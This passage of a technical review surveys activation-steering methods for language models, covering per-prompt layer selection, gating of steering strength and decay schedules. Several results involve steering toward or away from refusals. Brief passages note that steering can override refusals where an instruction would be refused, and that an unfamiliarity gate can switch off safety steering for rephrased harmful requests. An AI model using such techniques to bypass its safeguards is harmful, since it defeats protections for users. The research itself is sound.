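The oracle tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers on each question and kept the set with the largest lift. A greedy ranking used only 32 runs, each steering at a single layer, and combined the three layers with the largest individual lifts. Depending on the trait, it recovered 93% to 100% of the oracle's lift on Llama and 68% to 98% on Aya. The two methods often chose different sets, so a question usually has several sets that work almost equally well.

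Both methods need the right answer, so neither can run on a new prompt. W2S-Multi learns to predict the greedy ranking. It computes an embedding with an open model, compresses it to 25 numbers and feeds these to a small network that scores every layer. Where to Steer trains on one correct layer per question, so a layer that is nearly as good counts as wrong. W2S-Multi instead trains on the lifts at all 32 layers, so its network can learn that two layers are nearly tied.

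The table gives the lift in percentage points with three layers at α = 1, as a simple average over the six traits. The fixed set chosen with the answers is the three layers with the highest average individual lifts on the test questions.

| Choice of three layers | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same for every question | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Fixed set chosen with the answers | 24.1 | 14.6 |
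| W2S-Multi | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Greedy ranking (needs the answer) | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Oracle (needs the answer) | 32.5 | 21.7 |

W2S-Multi recovered an average of 93% of the oracle's lift across the six traits on Llama and 65% on Aya. The Aya percentages ranged from 23% for the trait "cognitive enhancement" to 92% for "desire to create allies", and were based on as few as eight questions per trait.

Small changes of layer can reverse the effect. One statement in the test for Christian belief denies any belief in God, so the matching answer is "No", and the unsteered Llama gave it a probability of 15%. Steering at layers 13 to 15, LayerNavigator's choice, lowered this to 12%. Steering at layers 11 to 13, as W2S-Multi chose, raised it to 68%. (The team picked this example from cases where its method succeeded.)

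### How much the answer format explains

A control experiment in the same paper suggests a simpler explanation for these gains. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered each question with the oracle's layers for a different question about the same trait and with the same right answer. On Llama, the average lift fell only from 32.5 to 29.0 points, still well above the 24.1 from the fixed set of layers chosen using the answers. On Aya, it fell from 21.7 to 14.9. W2S-Multi did only slightly better than this control, with lifts of 30.3 on Llama and 15.1 on Aya.

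Using another question's layers reduced the lift far more when the two questions had opposite answers than when they had the same answer. For the trait "maximise impact on world" on Llama, the lift was 33 points with a question's own layers, 30 with layers from a question with the same answer, and 13 with layers from a question with the opposite answer.

On Llama, most of the advantage over fixed layers could come from telling "Yes" questions from "No" questions. Two fixed sets of layers, one for each answer, might do nearly as well as a separate prediction for every prompt. In the control, however, a question's own layers beat the borrowed ones for all six traits on both models, so some of the variation is specific to the question.

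The answer matters because the steering vectors seem to promote particular words as well as the trait. On Llama, the fixed set chosen with the answers raised the probability of the matching answer by roughly 10 to 19 points when that answer was "Yes", but often lowered it when the answer was "No". Tan and colleagues had found similar biases in older models. The predictor in Where to Steer could use these biases too, since its embedding covers the question and both options. But it also improved results on full-sentence answers, where no single word marks the target, so the format is unlikely to explain all of its gains.

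W2S-Multi uses a separate direction classifier, a logistic regression on the same 25 numbers, to predict whether "Yes" or "No" matches the trait. The classifier was wrong on 3.4% of test questions. The system uses its prediction only to determine which answer should become more likely as it adds layers, and the steering vector stays the same.

On this test, the classifier could almost replace the steering. It picks the matching answer about 97% of the time, while Llama, steered at three layers chosen by W2S-Multi, gives that answer an average probability of about 94%. Yes-or-no questions are meant to stand in for behaviour in free text, but free text has no one-word target to predict, so an operator would need some other signal of progress.

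### Why more layers are not simply better

Each extra layer brings a smaller gain. On Llama, the average probability of the matching answer over all test questions was 78% without steering. With layers chosen by the greedy ranking, it rose to 87% with one layer, 93% with two and 95% with three. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, which explains part of the slowdown.

Overlap between the vectors probably explains another part. Between layers 13 and 19, where steering works best, the average cosine between two layers' vectors was 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya, reaching 0.92 for some neighbouring layers. Random directions in a space this large would have a cosine close to zero. A vector added at layer 15 stays in the residual stream, so adding a similar vector at layer 16 largely repeats the same change. On Llama, two layers tended to reinforce each other less when their vectors were more parallel,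 with rank correlations of about −0.5. Aya showed little or no such pattern.

Steering a third layer often helps very little. The oracle had to choose three layers, and on 33% of the Llama questions with room to improve and 61% of those on Aya, one of its choices was among the first three layers, where steering has almost no effect. In these cases, the third layer added 0.02 points on Llama and 0.15 on Aya. When the oracle chose a third layer from the middle of the network, that layer added 8.0 points on Llama and 7.3 on Aya.

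Steering too many layers can also ruin the text. Nelwan and Wicaksono asked the steered models to explain their answers in 200 tokens and counted a severe failure whenever perplexity rose by more than 100. Of 942 such failures, 915 came from Llama on a single trait, the desire to create allies. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three steered layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. No other combination of model and trait had more than 17 failures, so testing only the other traits would have revealed little of the problem. The layer choices that ruined Llama's text on this trait left Aya's intact, apparently because steering shifts Aya's logits much less.

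All 942 failures occurred with α = 1 in every layer, a setting where each added layer increases the total steering strength. The experiments also included a gentler schedule that divides the strength by √K, where K is the number of layers. By a rough calculation, five vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.65 add up to 4.2 times the length of one vector at full strength, but only 1.9 times at 1/√5.

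On questions with room to improve, steering at five layers from the greedy ranking raised perplexity on the fragile trait by 792 at full strength and by 11 on the gentler schedule. At three layers, the gentler schedule reduced W2S-Multi's lift on Llama by about a quarter.

Steering all 32 layers at full strength lowered the probability of the matching answer by 12 to 32 points on every Llama trait, and for some traits the output collapsed. At a strength of 1/√32 (about 0.18), steering the same layers raised the probability by 8 to 12 points. An operator therefore needs to consider the strength at each layer when choosing how many layers to steer.

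### When to stop adding layers

W2S-Multi's stopping rule adds layers in the order of the predicted ranking. After each one, it runs a short steered pass and measures two quantities: the probability of the answer that the direction classifier predicted, and the total probability of "Yes" and "No" among all possible tokens. It stops in any of three cases:

- The new layer raises the predicted answer's probability by less than 0.001.
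- The total for "Yes" and "No" falls below 0.3, a sign that the model may no longer be answering the question.
- That total drops by more than 0.3 in one step.

The system then uses the number of layers that gave the largest lift, excluding any step that triggered one of the last two conditions. It allows up to five layers if the unsteered model already favours the predicted answer, and up to three otherwise. On average it used 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya.

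On Llama, the rule raised perplexity by 5.6 on average, compared with 9.4 for always using three layers. Separating out the fragile trait shows where this difference came from. The lifts here cover all test questions, including those with no room to improve.

| Llama-3-8B traits | Lift, three layers | Lift, stopping rule | Perplexity rise, three layers | Perplexity rise, stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
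| Desire to create allies | 15.9 | 10.6 | 45.4 | 20.1 |
| Average of the other five | 16.8 | 17.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The whole improvement in perplexity comes from one trait, the desire to create allies, where the rule also reduced the lift by a third. On the other five traits, perplexity rose slightly more with the rule than without it.

The rule offers only indirect protection because it never checks the prose. In 86% of cases it stopped because the predicted answer was no longer gaining probability, and the two checks on "Yes" and "No" almost never fired. The rule reduced severe failures from five to three. In a replay of the recorded results, a rule that also measured the perplexity of text written at each step avoided all severe failures and kept slightly more lift, but it would have to generate text for every number of layers tested.

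The team set the rule's six constants in advance. A later search over 432 combinations improved the lift by only 0.23 points. The only constant with much effect was the limit of three layers for questions where the unsteered model does not favour the predicted answer. Lowering this limit to one reduced the average lift from 20.8 to 14.5 points. The search did not vary the strength, which stayed at one of the two preset schedules.

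### Individual failures and an outside test

With its stopping rule, W2S-Multi never lowered the average probability for any trait on either model below its unsteered level. LayerNavigator lowered it in eight combinations of trait and number of layers, all on Aya. Because an average can hide damage to single answers, Nelwan and Wicaksono also counted the answers that changed. W2S-Multi turned at most about one right answer in 100 into a wrong one for any trait. The fixed set chosen using the answers did much worse. With five layers, it corrected 228 of 2,400 answers and turned 249 right ones wrong.

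The unsteered models strongly favoured the wrong answer on 206 test questions. No layer-selection method, including the oracle, flipped the answer on 155 of them. Flipping those answers may require a different vector or a strength outside the two schedules.

Where to Steer and W2S-Multi both choose layers before the model starts to answer. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) found that the layers most receptive to a persona can shift during a response, and introduced a method that chooses layers again at every token while steering towards several personas at once. In its ablation, however, choosing again significantly improved steerability in only one of the combinations tested, and most of the gain came from steering the prompt, so choosing once per prompt may lose little.

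The need for labelled examples is a more practical obstacle. Both teams trained a separate predictor for each behaviour and model, and neither tested a predictor on a behaviour outside its training data. W2S-Multi's 200 training questions still require the right answer to each question and 6,400 steered runs, one for each question at each layer.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran W2S-Multi in their TopoSteer comparison. It averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for the main variant of TopoSteer. Its lead fell to 1.4 points without Qwen2.5-3B, where the gap was widest. Its average perplexity was slightly higher, at 14.5 against 13.8, and the full evaluation took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4.

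An outside test on Llama-3-8B found a smaller gain for W2S-Multi than Nelwan and Wicaksono reported. Both papers report 78% for the unsteered model and 84% for LayerNavigator, averaged over one to three layers. For W2S-Multi, Nelwan and Wicaksono report an average of 91% over the same layer counts, but the outside test found 86%, which cuts its lead over LayerNavigator from about seven points to less than two. A difference in how the two teams trained or ran the selector could explain the gap. Until the cause is known, an operator should compare W2S-Multi with a fixed set of layers on the behaviour in question before collecting labels at scale.

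## Scaling the strength for each token

Even when the layers suit the prompt, a fixed strength steers every token equally strongly. A gate, a small function of the current activation, can set the strength at each token, so it can leave a harmless sentence unchanged and strongly steer an insult two lines later. Schedules based on position in the answer also vary the strength, but they don't depend on the activation. The earliest gates only switch steering on or off. Later ones scale the edit, and the newest are trained on example answers to set the strength, which makes them similar to fine-tuning.

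### Switching steering on and off

Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses two vectors, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). The behaviour vector produces the change the operator wants, such as a refusal, and the condition vector marks the context that should trigger it, such as a harmful request. If the cosine similarity between the activation and the condition vector passes a threshold, the model adds the behaviour vector. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the official implementation runs this check only while the model reads the prompt, so one decision covers the whole answer.

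Even a single yes-or-no decision about whether to steer can prevent most of the damage from steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared steering every prompt with steering only the prompts that a classifier had marked as unsafe. In both cases, steering meant holding one learned feature at a high value to make the model refuse more often. All figures are percentages, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

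| | No steering | Always on | Only if marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe prompts | 58.3 | 96.0 | 85.9 |
| Refusals of safe prompts | 6.0 | 68.4 | 9.1 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 36.0 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 35.6 | 84.7 |

The switch gave up about a quarter of the extra refusals and avoided nearly all the harm to safe prompts and general ability.

However, CAST needs its own search to find the layer at which to compare the vectors, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that CAST is highly sensitive to these choices. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) set up CAST to detect toxic text in three models. They allowed any combination of up to three layers from the first half of the network and about 100 thresholds, giving tens of thousands of possible rules.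 The best rule for Gemma 2 2B steered when the similarity at layer 3 was below 0.006, and the best for Qwen 2.5 7B steered when the similarity at layers 1 and 5 was above 0.024. These rules reached an F1 score of only 0.70 to 0.73, so they often missed toxic text or flagged harmless text.

A condition can also determine the sign of the strength. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) tries to make models judge arguments by their logic rather than by whether the conclusion is believable. It uses a negative α when the activation resembles those of valid arguments and a positive α otherwise. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a modified gate called K-CAST raised accuracy by up to 15 points and clearly beat CAST. On a Qwen model of the same size, the two did about equally well.

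### Pushing as far as the boundary

An on/off rule still applies the same push to a mild case and a severe one. Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2025, calculates the size of the push from a linear classifier. The classifier estimates the probability of the unwanted behaviour, p̂, from the activation. MERA then looks for the shortest edit that brings this probability down to a threshold τ:

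minimise ‖v‖² subject to p̂(h + v) ≤ τ

For a linear classifier, the solution is a simple formula. Let s = w·h + b be the classifier's score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, and let t be the score that corresponds to τ. If s is at most t, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise,

h ← h − ((s − t) / ‖w‖²) w

If w = (2, 0), b = 0 and τ = 0.5, then t = 0. An activation at (0.5, 3) has a score of 1 and moves to (0, 3). One at (2, 3) has a score of 4 and moves four times as far, also ending at (0, 3). One at (−1, 3) has a score of −2, which is already below t, so it does not move. This is equivalent to capping a coordinate, with a classifier supplying the direction and the cap.

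MERA replaces the strength with a probability threshold, which the operator still has to calibrate. According to *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), MERA beat several baselines, including contrastive activation addition, but mainly suits tasks with known answers, not open-ended text. MERA's formula also works only for pushes along a classifier's direction, so an operator cannot use it with other kinds of edits.

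### A gate between 0 and 1

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, separates the gate from the edit. It uses three small sets of text:

- The source set shows the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic sentences.
- The target set shows the behaviour the operator wants instead.
- The control set contains text that steering should leave alone.

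The edit comes from the source and target sets, and the gate from the source and control sets. A target set as broad as "any harmless text" can also serve as the control set. If the target set consists of a few refusal phrases, the operator needs a separate control set, because otherwise the gate's training data would contain only toxic text and refusals, with no ordinary sentences.

For each steered layer, DSAS averages the activations over all tokens in a training sentence and reduces the averages to their five main directions of variation. A logistic regression then learns to tell source sentences from control sentences:

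g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

At run time, the model computes g for every token at every steered layer and mixes the original activation with the steered one, T(h):

h ← (1 − g) h + g T(h)

If the edit is plain addition, the gated update is h ← h + gαv, where the gate g sets the fraction of the edit applied to each token. With α = 2, a gate of 0.1 adds 0.2v to h, and a gate of 0.9 adds 1.8v.

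The same mixing works for edits that don't add a vector. LinEAS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, multiplies each coordinate by one learned number and adds another. It trains these numbers at all layers together so that source activations resemble target activations. If LinEAS would change a coordinate from 4 to 3, a gate of 0.1 changes it to 3.9 and a gate of 0.9 changes it to 3.1.

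The training labels apply to whole sentences, but the gate has to work on single tokens. The team tested it on 2,000 internet comments in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic comments, the gate ranked a marked token above an unmarked one in 70% to 76% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. It therefore tends to steer more strongly on toxic tokens, but it makes many errors. The gate made generation 2% to 6% slower than plain addition did.

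### Results on toxicity

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained each edit and gate on 32 sentences per set. They then had three models continue prompts designed to provoke toxic text and measured toxicity with a separate classifier. For each method, they report results at the strength that produced the least toxic output while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3% of its original value. The table gives toxic output in percent. Inference-time intervention (ITI) pushes activations across a classifier's boundary.

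| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| Addition | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Addition with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
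| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |

The gate reduced toxicity for every edit on every model. These comparisons are the most informative in the table because the two rows in each pair differ only in the gate. Much of the benefit arises because a gate that spares ordinary text lets the operator raise the strength further before reaching the limits on perplexity and MMLU.

The results against rival gates are less consistent. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST beat two of the three DSAS combinations and left MMLU accuracy intact. It did worst on Gemma, where its rule seldom triggered, so a higher strength could not help. CAST also used a different vector and different layers from DSAS, so the table compares whole systems rather than the gates alone.

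The small training sets probably hurt AlphaSteer's results. AlphaSteer learns a full matrix that turns an activation into a push toward refusal, with a constraint that keeps the push close to zero on harmless text. Gemma's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so the matrix has about 5.3 million entries per layer, while a DSAS gate has about 2,300 parameters. With only 32 sentences per set, a matrix that large can easily overfit. A test with thousands of sentences might rank the two methods differently.

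Gating also did better in an independent experiment on a different behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models toward answering "unknown" to factual questions, with strengths matched so that gated and ungated steering did equal harm on one group of questions. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and with low confidence, gated steering raised the share of "unknown" answers by 29 points in Llama (25 without the gate), 25 in Qwen (12 without) and 17 in Gemma (15 without).

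### What DSAS leaves to the operator

DSAS still has a global strength, which the researchers swept from 0 to 10 for every method. They could not reuse the value that suited ungated steering. An edit trained on sentence averages spans the gap between toxic and harmless sentences, but toxic sentences consist largely of harmless words, so averaging narrows that gap. When the researchers used the gate to sort individual tokens in Gemma, the gap between toxic and harmless tokens was 2.84 times as large. A gated edit acts mainly on the toxic tokens, so it needs a strength well above 1.

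The gate also depends on data that a linear classifier can separate. The classifier correctly labeled 76% to 80% of 600 new comments from the training collection. When the team added increasing amounts of noise to one model's training activations, the classifier's output settled near 0.5 for every token, which is equivalent to ordinary steering at half strength. A gate that fails this way does little more harm than ordinary steering, but it no longer protects ordinary text.

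The classifier separates the sets better at some layers than at others, and DSAS can skip layers where its accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. The best threshold was zero for toxicity, and the team used 75% for other concepts. An alternative removes this setting by multiplying each gate by 2A − 1, where A is the classifier's accuracy at that layer, so a layer gets no steering if the classifier is at chance and the full edit if it is perfect. This gave nearly the same trade-off in the tests but required a higher global strength.

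Even with a good gate, a bad edit still harms the text where it is applied. One demonstration steered Qwen away from bananas, a harmless substitute for offensive content. Without a gate, addition turned the opening of a fairy tale into a passage about programming. With the gate, the story continued normally. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, gated addition produced incoherent text about numbered text files. LinEAS with the same kind of gate produced coherent text about apples and oranges.

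The researchers also trained the gate and the LinEAS edit together. Without a penalty for changing the control text, the gates moved close to 1 for every token, so the steering was almost the same as without a gate. With the penalty, the best version cut toxicity in Gemma to 0.91%, but on the two Qwen models joint training was no better than separate training. Its success also depended on the function that shaped the gate's output.

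### Learning the strength from example answers

A DSAS gate learns to recognise text that needs steering, which is a different task from finding the strength that produces the best answer. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train the strength for the second task directly. Their method, CLAS, steers at every layer, with

h ← h + (w·h + b) d

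Here d is a steering vector of length 1, and w and b are learned separately for each layer. The strength, w·h + b, can be any size, positive or negative.

This form includes several simpler edits. If w is zero, the strength is always b, which is ordinary addition. If w = −d and b = 3, the edit sets the coordinate along d to 3, whatever it was before. If w = −0.5d and b = 1.5, an activation whose coordinate is −1 gets a push of 2, and one already at 3 gets none. The gate can also depend on parts of the activation unrelated to d, such as those that represent whether the model is writing code or prose.

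Training has two stages. The first computes the steering vectors from about 200 labelled prompts, usually with a classifier called a recursive feature machine, though a difference of means also works. The second uses ten prompts that do not ask for the behaviour, each paired with an answer that shows it. Both w and b start at zero and are adjusted to make these answers more probable, while the language model and d stay fixed. Another ten pairs determine when to stop.

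Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks, including step-by-step mathematics, translation, positive film reviews and overriding refusals, with 50 test prompts each. The table gives the average score out of 100. LoRA and ReFT are two common methods of lightweight fine-tuning.

| Method, with ten example answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
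| DSAS gate | 67.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 |
| CLAS | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| CLAS with random directions | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| ReFT | 69.8 | 77.2 | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| LoRA | 71.7 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 56.8 |

CLAS beat constant strength by 8 to 21 points, and tuning took minutes, while the sweep took between half an hour and three hours. The largest gains were about 35 points, on step-by-step mathematics and on avoiding repetition. A constant strength did about as well on positive reviews and refusals of toxic requests, and better on ornate vocabulary.

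The gain comes from letting the strength depend on the activation. When the researchers used the same training to learn one constant per layer, the scores fell to between 36 and 54, well below those from the ordinary sweep. But their constant-strength baseline could be better, because it applies one value of α at every layer even though activations differ greatly in size between layers. They also did not include a comparison with steering at a single well-chosen layer.

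The DSAS row differs from the toxicity results because the two tests measure different things. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues rewarded methods for leaving ordinary text alone. In most of the 11 tasks here, every test prompt needs steering, so a gate that can only reduce the steering strength is of little use.

CLAS can also steer parts of one answer in opposite directions. The team asked for structured output with three fields: a negative rewrite of a passage, a positive rewrite and an exact copy. With CLAS, the model produced both rewrites, kept the required format and copied the passage almost perfectly. A constant strength has a single sign, so it can push toward only one of the two sentiments.

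### Side effects of the trained gate

CLAS often harms other tasks more than a constant strength does. The researchers steered each model toward one task, then measured the average change in score over all 11 tasks, including the target.

| Target task | Model | CLAS | Constant strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | −6.6 | −13.5 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B | −5.6 | −14.3 |
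| Refusing toxic requests | Llama-3.1-8B | −7.8 | −12.2 |
| Refusing toxic requests | Llama-3.1-70B | −30.5 | −8.0 |
| Overriding refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | −18.7 | +1.1 |
| Overriding refusals | Llama-3.1-70B | −13.1 | +3.5 |

Scores on individual tasks sometimes fell by more than these averages. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to override refusals lowered its mathematics score by 82 points with CLAS and by 2 with a constant strength. The CLAS training objective rewards the ten example answers but does not separately penalize changes to unrelated text. DSAS uses a control set to limit such changes, and adding one to CLAS would be a natural fix.

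Asking for the behaviour in the prompt also works well. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 86.8, against 86.3 for CLAS, excluding the task of overriding refusals. Steering has the advantage when the operator cannot rely on an instruction, for instance because the model would refuse it.

### How close this is to fine-tuning

Multiplying out the CLAS formula gives

h ← (I + d wᵀ) h + b d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. The added matrix, d wᵀ, consists of just two vectors multiplied together. LoRA and ReFT, in the small versions that Hsu and colleagues tested, also add a matrix of this kind at each layer and train it on the same example answers. They learn both vectors, whereas CLAS takes d from labelled prompts and learns only w. Leaving the original weights alone does not set CLAS apart, since an operator can also keep a LoRA adapter separate and switch it off.

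One possible advantage of fixing d is that CLAS has less to learn, which should help when data are scarce. With ten example answers, CLAS beat both fine-tuning methods on the three larger models, though it also had the labelled prompts. With 100, LoRA overtook it on Llama-3.1-8B, by 87.2 to 82.7, and on the 1-billion-parameter model. With 450, CLAS was ahead again on all but the smallest model. So the advantage is clear only when there are very few examples.

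The other advantage is that an operator knows what d represents. The directions used in CLAS identified the relevant concept with 93% to 97% accuracy, averaged over layers. The directions learned by LoRA were 70% to 74% accurate, not much better than the 66% to 68% for random directions. An operator can therefore use the CLAS vector to monitor a behaviour as well as steer it.

The results with random directions weaken this second argument. On Qwen, CLAS with random directions scored higher than the proper vectors did at a constant strength. On six of the 11 tasks, including mathematics and translation, random directions worked about as well in CLAS as the proper ones. Random directions have no relevant meaning, so in those cases the trained gates must be producing the behaviour through the pattern of pushes across layers and tokens. Knowing what d represents does not explain what w has learned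 to detect. CLAS is best understood as a restricted form of fine-tuning and needs the same tests for side effects.

### Steering toward a language and a behaviour together

An operator may want an answer that is both in Polish and formal. When both edits are applied, each gate reads activations that the other edit has already changed. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, address this by training the gates together. They start with separately trained CLAS gates and continue training with both edits switched on, using answers that have both properties.

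They tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 126 combinations of nine languages and 14 behaviours, such as humorous or serious, toxic or non-toxic. The score is the harmonic mean of separate ratings for language, behaviour and relevance, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, the harmonic mean of 90 and 30 is 45, while their ordinary average is 60.

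| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CLAS, gates trained together | 82.5 |
| CLAS, second gate trained with the first held fixed | 78.3 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.4 |
| CLAS, gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |

Joint training beat an instruction by 10 points, while separately trained gates fell 8 points short of it. The gates worked for six languages outside the training set. Joint training needs example answers and another round of training for each new combination.

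Even the jointly trained gates reduced accuracy on general knowledge. On two Llama models, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant strengths. A single CLAS gate reduced it much less, to 68.1%, while a single constant strength reduced it to 62.3%.

Gurgurov and colleagues' method still depends on a sweep over strengths, although they present it as a way to avoid manual sweeps over layers and strengths. It removes the choice of layer by steering at every layer. But the first stage of training adds a penalty that pulls each gate's output toward the best constant strength, which comes from a sweep. Without the penalty, the gates could settle on outputs close to zero, and performance fell substantially. The team also searched over the penalty's weight and the learning rate. The trained gate improves on the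 result of the sweep.

### Scaling single coordinates

AUSteer, from Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, adapts the strength without training a gate. It edits at most 100 individual coordinates, chosen from anywhere in the model. For each coordinate, it counts how often the value is higher in the good example of a pair than in the bad one. If the value is higher in 90% of pairs, or lower in 90%, the score r is 0.9. The coordinates with the highest scores then change in proportion to their current values:

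x ← x + αrx if the value is usually higher in good examples, and x ← x − αrx if it is usually lower

With α = 0.5 and r = 0.9, a coordinate at 2 rises to 2.9 and one at 0.2 rises to 0.29.

The reason to edit so little is that neighbouring coordinates can have opposite effects. Feng and colleagues steered parts of one attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat on yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.5% correctly. Steering the whole head raised this to 73.7%, and steering one coordinate alone raised it to 74.5%, while steering some other coordinates lowered it. They picked that coordinate by comparing results from many, so its 0.8-point advantage over the whole head may be partly luck.

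The operator still has to set the global strength α and the number of coordinates. The formula also moves some negative values in the wrong direction. If a coordinate averages −1 in good examples and −3 in bad ones, AUSteer increases its magnitude because its average is higher in the good examples. With α = 0.5 and r = 1, a value of −2 then becomes −3, the average for the bad examples.

### Prompts unlike the training data

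A linear gate can take an extreme value on unfamiliar text even when that value is wrong. If control sentences score around −2 on the classifier's scale and toxic ones around 2, a mathematics problem that scores 10 gets a gate of almost exactly 1, although it resembles neither group. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, COBRAS, with a second check that measures how close a prompt lies to the examples used to derive the steering edit.

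The check compares the activation at the end of the prompt with both sets of examples and gives it a score for unfamiliarity. It then finds the share r of familiar reference prompts with a lower score, and sets

g = the smaller of 1 and (1 − r) / (1 − p)

The operator chooses p, the share of reference prompts that should receive full steering. With p = 0.9, a prompt less familiar than 95% of the reference prompts gets half the strength, and one less familiar than all of them gets none. COBRAS computes this factor once per prompt. A separate factor, which varies by token, weakens the steering when the activation already points toward the desired behaviour.

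The researchers also built a simpler version of the gate, based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples, that works with other steering methods. They added it to four methods trained to make Llama-3.1-8B more truthful. Accuracy on MMLU and on school mathematics returned almost to its unsteered level, but scores on the truthfulness test, which combine truth and informativeness, fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. COBRAS scored 68.1% without a gate and 63.6% with this one, compared with 43.0% for the unsteered model.

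Leaving unfamiliar prompts unsteered is a sensible default when the goal is to change style, but it can be the wrong one for safety, because the gate may also switch off when someone phrases a harmful request in a way that the examples did not cover.

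## Changing the strength during generation

Gates such as DSAS and CLAS set the strength from the content of each token. An operator can also vary the strength with position, steering hard at the start of an answer and gently or not at all later, because the effect of constant steering builds up as the answer grows. The simplest version, Prefix Steering, steers only the first few positions. It often keeps most of the control while doing less harm to the model's other abilities.

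### Why a constant push builds up

A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which let each token use information from earlier tokens. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The model stores the keys and values in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

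Steering one token changes the keys and values that later layers compute from it, and these stay in the cache. Suppose the prompt has 50 unsteered tokens and a head attends equally to all tokens. After 10 steered tokens, a sixth of the head's attention weight falls on steered positions, and after 200, four fifths does. Each new token therefore gets its own steering plus a growing contribution from earlier steered tokens. The words already written also add to the effect. After three polite sentences, a model would probably stay polite without steering, but a constant strength still steers it as strongly as on the first word.

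Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that these effects compound across layers and tokens until they cause oversteering. Their method instead edits the cached keys and values of the last prompt token once, at every layer, before the model starts generating text. They used it to make six small models reason step by step on four benchmarks. It scored higher than ordinary activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations and averaged 1.1 percentage points higher across all 24, but a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning did about as well as cache steering. The user still has to choose separate strengths for the keys and values, and the team searched for both on each model and dataset.

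### Fading the push on a schedule

A less drastic remedy is to lower the strength as the model generates its answer. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) compared three schedules on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, steering it toward other languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style. A constant strength gave good control, but the text got worse as the strength, α, rose. At α = 4, one answer used only Italian words and made no sense. Lowering the strength linearly to zero kept the control and damaged the text less, although perplexity still rose sharply at high strengths for safety and formality.

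Steering only the first step mostly failed, except for behaviours the model already showed by default. When the researchers steered toward Italian and asked for two types of desert, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate".

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, uses a much steeper fall:

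α_t = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

t is the number of tokens generated so far, and ω and k set the rate of decay. The table compares this schedule with others, all starting at a strength of 1.

| Schedule | After 10 tokens | After 50 tokens | After 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, reaching zero at 128 tokens | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Exponential, exp(−t/128) | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Xie's rule with ω = 0.5 and k = 3 | 0.005 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
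| First five positions only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, Xie's rule applies 94% of its total steering strength in the first five positions, so it is close to steering only a short prefix.

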